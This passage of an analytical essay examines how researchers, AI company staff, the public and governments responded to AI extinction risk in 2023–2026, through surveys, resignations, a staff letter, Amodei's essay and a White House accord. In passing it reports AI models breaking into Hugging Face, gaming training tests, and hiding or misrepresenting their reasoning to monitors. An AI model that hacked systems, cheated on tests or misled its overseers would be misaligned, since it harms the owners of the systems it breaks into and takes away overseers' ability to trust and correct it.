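The link could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers and learn the vocabulary. Suppose a survey reaches ten safety researchers, all of whom know a term and none of whom call the risk overstated. It also reaches 100 other people, 20 of whom know the term. Among these others, 45% call the risk overstated, whether or not they know the term. Overall, 30% of the people who know the term will call the risk overstated, compared with 45% of those who don't. The survey would show this 15-point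 gap even though learning the term changed nobody's mind.

One part of Field's study could have distinguished between the two explanations. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence that arguments are useless, since the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past that stage, or about 22 for each text. However, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study hardly changed their minds either, even though they were familiar with the subject after spending 80 hours on it.

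### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. All three had known the techniques for decades and saw the same language models appear in 2022 and 2023, but only Hinton and Bengio became alarmed.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he no longer thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason was that models such as GPT-4 knew far more than any person, although they had far fewer connections than a human brain. Another was an advantage of digital models that he had recognized while trying to make computers work more like brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each study something different and then pool what they have learned directly, whereas people have to explain things to one another.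 He concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind. The new models prompted him to reconsider, although he could have made the argument about copying years earlier.

Bengio had heard the arguments from his students and read them in Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but he hadn't taken them to heart. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. After ChatGPT, he changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years. He later attributed his slowness to take the risk seriously partly to a natural wish to feel good about his work, and said that thinking about his children and grandchild had made the danger hard to ignore. The arguments had little effect on him until ChatGPT led him to expect human-level AI sooner, which fits Gates's finding that researchers seldom worry about AGI unless they expect it.

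Most of their colleagues didn't follow them. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the median researcher in an AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In Grace's survey a year later the median was still 5%, but respondents now gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 instead of 2060. The new models seem to have changed researchers' views on how soon AI will outperform people much more than their views on how dangerous it will be.

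LeCun puts the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1%. He has argued that language models have no real grasp of the physical world, no lasting memory and little ability to plan, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he said that before people worry urgently about controlling systems smarter than themselves, they should have some hint of how to design one smarter than a house cat. He also thinks the urge to dominate comes from humans' evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, so engineers can leave it out of AI systems.

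LeCun's first reason, especially the part about planning, looks weaker now that agents can work for hours without help. He could still reply that proving theorems doesn't require much knowledge of the physical world. Most pessimists worry about instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an urge to dominate, so his second reason doesn't address their argument.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all saw the same results, so the results can't be the whole explanation. They mattered to Hinton and Bengio because both saw language models as a large step towards human-level intelligence, while LeCun thought such models were mostly a detour.

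### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they don't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories and found that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The statement later passed 1,300 signatures.

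*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of all the signatories, 267 didn't give their names.

Seventy signatories added comments, and several described what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month, which has greatly sped up the company's progress. His colleague Alex Cloud had written code by hand a year earlier but now gave Claude instructions and let it run the experiments. The pace kept surprising Stephanie Chan of Google, however often she revised her predictions. A data engineer at Meta called the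 Hugging Face break-in an undeniable warning.

Other signatories hoped the statement would help AI companies coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help create common knowledge that companies may need to do so. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in every company, and in China, could see that everyone else wanted to slow down too. A public list of worried people is one way to avoid the mistake of the students in the smoke-filled room, who stayed calm because the others looked calm.

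But the signatures don't show how worried the signatories are. One compared a rogue superintelligence to a chess opponent that people would certainly lose to. Another thought good outcomes were the most likely, and a third didn't consider the present pace dangerous. Signing also took less courage than it might seem, at least at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Altman also called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

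### September to November

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment "calls for extreme caution". He argued that AI could become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it didn't match them all, and that the more it surpasses, the harder it is to tell how capable it is. He favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow AI companies down, although he expected people to need more powerful AI to make later systems safe.

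Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private firms shouldn't be making such decisions alone. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no documents and no examples of specific failures. That criticism is fair, because he told outsiders what insiders believe but gave them little new reason to believe it.

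Evan Hubinger answered the next day that Coxon was right, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and many other outlets reported his reply. Hubinger had already been writing about how training could give AI the wrong goals since at least 2019, before he joined Anthropic, but it was new for the company's head of alignment research to give such a figure in public.

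Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression. If he is right, senior people may be more worried because they see more, including unreleased models and internal test results. They may also have been more worried to begin with. Several of Anthropic's founders, who are now among its most senior people, left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety.

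Not everyone who followed the year's events closely was persuaded. Klainerman, a mathematician known for work on black holes, wrote *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) after OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results. He accepts that machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks that used to be signs of intelligence, but doubts that they can invent new concepts or keep improving themselves without human help. He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of a cell's components but, after seventy years of trying, can't get them to sustain one another. Similarly, he thinks an AI that improves parts of its own code is a long way from one that drives its own progress indefinitely.

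The comparison is a good reason not to assume that METR's speed-up at Anthropic will continue by itself, but a weaker reason to feel safe. If Pachocki is right, an AI could be very dangerous without inventing anything like calculus, and people could supply whatever new ideas it needed.

On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the gap between what the best models can do and what people can control was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried mainly that rewarding models during training for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it to satisfy human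 monitors. Some thought developers could fix these problems, while others wanted developers to stop training new models.

If those accounts are accurate, they are evidence about control as well as speed, so they are more relevant to the risk than another mathematical proof. But outsiders can't check them, and two dozen people can't show what thousands of employees think. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

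### Advertising, and why believers keep building

Many people suspect that such warnings are a form of marketing. Freedom Bunker, a political website, opens its account of the November report, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026), with "AI FUD is back" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Some also suspect that the companies want rules that would hold back their competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks has made this charge about calls for more scrutiny of models that anyone can download.

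The suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive describes his own product as almost too powerful, because he might say so whether he was frightened or selling, so the statement is little evidence of either. Coxon is much harder to explain this way, because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, Forlini reports, just before the company went public at a valuation that some expected to approach $2 trillion. The November warnings were also poor advertising. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day the warnings appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, though a single day's fall can have many causes. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that before their share sales, Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to assure governments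 that their models don't pose unacceptable risks.

A company can be sincerely afraid and still ask for the rules that suit it best. Sacks's complaint about rules is therefore a reason to examine what the companies propose, but it doesn't show that they are lying about the danger.

Marks says people who believe the warnings keep working on AI because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon describes the second motive at Anthropic, where he says people understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly.

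Suppose an Anthropic researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if every company slows down, 20% if they all race, and 22% if Anthropic drops out while the others keep racing. She can't slow the others by herself, so staying in looks two percentage points safer than leaving. She also has an excellent reason to sign a letter asking for a way to slow every company down. Her views are consistent, and she can sincerely believe in the danger while thinking Anthropic should stay in the race.

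The 22% is her least reliable number. Staff at every company can think that theirs is the careful one, and each company that stays in the race makes the others hurry. If Anthropic's departure would take enough pressure off its rivals to reduce the risk to 18%, then by the same reasoning she should stop. She has no good way to measure this, and her salary and probably her shares depend on the answer. OpenAI's staff face the same temptation. The company paused training after the July break-in, but on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

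### Peers or evidence

Colleagues affect how worried people are. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, found that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had. The two companies have models of broadly similar ability, so their staff see much the same evidence. Recruitment and company culture probably explain most of the difference. Anthropic has attracted people who were already worried about AI, and anyone who joins works alongside them.

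Outsiders therefore shouldn't treat 1,300 signatures as 1,300 independent judgements. Many signatories had used the same few models and talked to the same colleagues, much as Kauk's 241 language models had learned from the same text.

Pressure from colleagues, however, is a poor explanation for why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in 2023. They were moving away from the typical view in their field, and they had to accept that their life's work might be dangerous. A person who changes his mind in an unpopular and unwelcome direction is probably responding to evidence. Both men were responding to evidence about how soon AI would surpass people, which they combined with arguments about control that had been available for years.

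In 2026 the influence of evidence is harder to separate from the influence of peers. A source told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader change of thinking inside the companies. But in June, before the break-in, the commentator Andrew Curran noticed attitudes shifting among the people he knew at the companies, and he attributed the shift to what staff were seeing in internal tests. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and more than 1,100 people signed it on the first day. Most of them can't have formed their views in that week. The break-in probably convinced some people and prompted many more to say what they already thought.

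Gates's 97 researchers would be a good group to interview again, because Gates recorded what they believed before ChatGPT, including which of the two arguments they rejected and why. New interviews could show whether those who have since become worried now accept the arguments, or had already accepted them and only changed their minds about the date.

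## What moved the public and governments

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked the same question again that November, and MarketingProfs reports the answers from late 2024.

| When | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
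| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

Public worry fell by ten percentage points while language models improved enormously, so better AI evidently doesn't alarm people by itself. According to YouGov, worry began to rise again during 2025.

Other wordings gave much higher figures in 2023. In July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 70% did. In August, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, though people can easily believe this without worrying about it.

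A reader of *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that even "how concerned" is ambiguous. Of two people who think extinction is equally unlikely, one may answer that she isn't very concerned because it's unlikely, while the other may say he is very concerned because it would be so terrible.

### The parties change places

In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that this has since reversed, based on the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

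| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

The national figure was the same in 2026 as in 2023 because a ten-point fall among Republicans offset a ten-point rise among Democrats. The changes were largest among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed.

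Opinion about extinction has split similarly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If news about AI itself were the main influence, both groups would probably have moved in the same direction. Party loyalty may explain more, since President Trump favours rapid development. If so, some of the new concern could disappear under a Democratic president who also favoured it.

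Conservatives worry about AI too. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters around the beginning of March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Very conservative voters were among the most worried, at 63%. Perhaps they find losing control easier to imagine than extinction.

### September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's warning and a call for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to the 63% that made headlines. Among 2024 voters, the total was 61% on the right and 72% on the left.

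Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

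All four polls asked about the pace of development, but they offered different choices.

| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

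Politico's 48% probably includes many people who would have chosen slowing down if the poll had offered that option. When Quinnipiac offered it, only 30% wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, also found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. A clear majority supports going more slowly, but not the halt that MIRI wants.

The public's fears also differ from MIRI's. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears a terrorist with an engineered virus and someone who fears a misaligned superintelligence would both count towards the 73%. In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo found that 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence. Android Central reported the same survey under a headline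 about most Americans expecting AI to destroy humanity. Those answers can be consistent if people expect humans to use AI to destroy humanity, but someone who doesn't expect superhuman AI hasn't accepted the pessimists' argument.

It isn't clear that the events of the summer changed many minds. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, much the same as in March. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Each Reuters/Ipsos poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin on the change is about four (3 × √2), and the rise could easily be due to chance. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had much less effect on the public than on people who work in AI.

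### From agreeing to paying

Telling a pollster that AI might destroy humanity takes little effort. Someone who took the danger seriously might also rank it above other problems, base their vote on it, or give something up to reduce it.

The polls are weak evidence of how the public ranks AI risk against other concerns. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals, so the poll doesn't show which mattered more to them.

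Votes are hard to interpret as well. Candidates in the November midterm elections argued about data centres, regulation and jobs, and people who vote against a data centre may only be objecting to higher electricity bills. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, yet few thought either party had an advantage on the subject, so a worried voter had no obvious party to support.

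Many people say they would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% disagreed. But the CBS poll found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China. The public seems to want both safety and the lead, which gives politicians little guidance about which to give up.

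A delay is also easy to accept for anyone who seldom uses AI. Pollsters would learn more by asking people whether they would still support a pause if it cut the value of their pensions by a tenth.

### Other countries

Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. On average across the six, 12% thought destruction almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

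In Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), 53% of Canadians and the same share of Britons were also willing to let other countries get ahead for the sake of safety. By contrast, nearly half of Trump's voters thought America mustn't fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told reporters that fear was outpacing experience, since a third of the respondents had never or hardly ever used AI. But in YouGov's 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, which suggests that inexperience is not the main cause.

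Attitudes to AI in general are more positive. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. This is compatible with Politico's results, because a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what later systems might do. But Politico polled only rich Western countries, so we can't conclude from its results that the fear is worldwide.

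Even within the West, opinion differs. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. More than four in ten people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or said they didn't know.

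### An evening at Harvard

Polls can't show how people respond when someone explains the argument for doom to them properly. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

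Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, from 40–60% to the next of the seven ranges people could choose from. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

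| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% |

If newcomers are responding to arguments, they should move most, because they are less likely to have heard the arguments before. But they would also move most if they were simply the easiest people for a good speaker to sway. Kestin could distinguish these explanations by inviting another group of newcomers to spend an evening with an equally good sceptic. If their estimates fell just as far, the study would have measured persuasiveness more than the strength of the argument. We can learn very little from the experts' row, since only two experts changed their answers.

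Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, and he and Kestin acknowledge its limits. It had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and people may have felt they ought to give a higher estimate afterwards. Even before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The study also can't show whether the new estimates lasted a week.

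### Whether to mention extinction

People who came to hear about a book with that title wanted to hear about extinction, but campaigners disagree about whether to raise it with other audiences. Some advise talking instead about lost jobs, AI-assisted terrorism or the water that data centres use, because listeners already find these believable.

Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, that avoiding the subject usually backfires. People notice when someone emphasizes a worry he privately considers secondary. Rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there may be no time to lead the public gradually from small dangers to large ones. He also thinks the caution is unnecessary. At one dinner, guests who were "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that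 he was far more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe everybody out, perhaps within three years.

When Scott Alexander was giving out grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with better connections, and MIRI cited its moral clarity. In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, he notes that MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages. More moderate groups think a measured tone keeps universities, companies and governments listening. Independent evidence would be useful here, because each side believes its sincere opinion is also the best publicity.

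Alexander also explains that a blunt warning may fail because people constantly hear about approaching catastrophes, such as falling sperm counts or dying bees, and ignore them. Each would change everything if it were true, but none is obviously true and acting on it would be inconvenient. Ignoring such warnings has often served people well. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and taking it more seriously would have been far worse. But the same habit left the United States unprepared for COVID. Anyone who warns of extinction therefore has to explain why AI should be an exception.

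Polls show that the public worries more about misuse than about AI acting alone. But most people are also willing to say they fear for human survival, so the subject can't be as off-putting as cautious campaigners assume.

A randomised experiment would be much better evidence. Researchers could show one group a message about extinction, another a message about jobs and a third nothing about AI, then ask everyone a month later whether they support a slowdown. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about four percentage points. Recording who wrote to a politician or gave money would make the evidence better still. Field's experiment assigned short texts at random, but few of the participants were new to AI.

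Soares's argument about honesty doesn't depend on such results. If he thinks everyone will die, he should say so. The dispute is only about people who say something other than what they believe, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% and is more afraid of engineered viruses is just as honest when she talks about viruses.

### Amodei's essay

For years, Amodei had avoided calling for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that AI companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group could take over much of the world's internet-connected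 machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when many people asked for one, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thinks one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk. He therefore sides with Christiano against Yudkowsky on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems.

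The essay proposes three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
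- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Financial Express reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and that Elon Musk also backed Amodei. For the international talks, Amodei suggested a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). But The Indian Express points out that he also wants to keep advanced chips away from China and prevent it from overtaking the United States. China might be reluctant to slow down on terms designed to keep it behind.

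The first step is the most concrete, and METR's study at Anthropic that autumn shows its value and its weakness. METR could measure the company's speed-up only because it had inside access, but it couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Evaluators are a limited safeguard when the company decides what they can publish, even if they can look at everything.

### Trump, Congress and the accord

Trump had no sympathy for a slowdown at first, and in mid-September he dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". That same week the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke at a Washington forum that called for much stronger controls, though the two men agree on almost nothing else.

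On 29 September, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent auditor should assess it, and a board committee should oversee the results. Companies should also prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed such incidents, so the July break-in and others like it probably influenced the text.

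Trump called the accord morally binding, but it isn't a law, and he said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. It also does little to build the kind of fire alarm Grace described, because companies without a shared test can't agree beforehand which result should make them all stop.

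On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) warn in *AISN #83* that the accord's title refers to AI in general. The change complicates efforts to ban superintelligence, since officials may now use that word for an ordinary chatbot.

In September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. The magazine objects that the ban would cover today's AI too, which is the problem of definition that Cappelen and colleagues raised. The bill hasn't become law. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive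 self-improvement, which might be easier to define.

Trump, who had called the danger a hoax in September, softened his tone later in the autumn without changing his policy much. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, November 2026). Polls and the approaching elections may have influenced him as much as any evidence did.

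### Brussels and London

European leaders were more receptive. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in September that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. She invited the leading companies to discuss how the EU could help. Her influence is limited because almost none of the most advanced developers are European, and the EU had spent much of the previous year trying to catch up with America and China.

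On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham also warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction, which is the concern that pessimists raise.

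### Whether this is an effective response

This is a large change from 2023, when the heads of the AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction and kept building. Chief executives have asked for limits on their own industry, and a president has signed a safety agreement. The July break-in is part of the reason, since Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons. But he wrote two months after it became public, and he might not have written at all if AI hadn't also been speeding up.

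How effective the response seems depends on where people think the danger lies. People who think it comes mainly from careless companies can point to outside evaluators, board committees and more open reporting of incidents. These could prevent the next break-in if the companies keep their promises even when doing so costs them money. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument will see that nobody has agreed to stop, and that better supervision doesn't solve the problem of aligning a superhuman AI.

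Both can accept the pace of development as a test, because Amodei himself asked companies to slow down. METR's data ran until 29 October, almost seven weeks after his essay, and showed no slowdown at Anthropic. That was too soon for a change of policy to have much effect, but nothing signed since then requires any company to slow down.

The diplomacy is also slow. Amodei's six to twelve months run from March to September 2027. Britain will hold the G20 presidency for all of that year and could easily still be negotiating its compact when that period ends.
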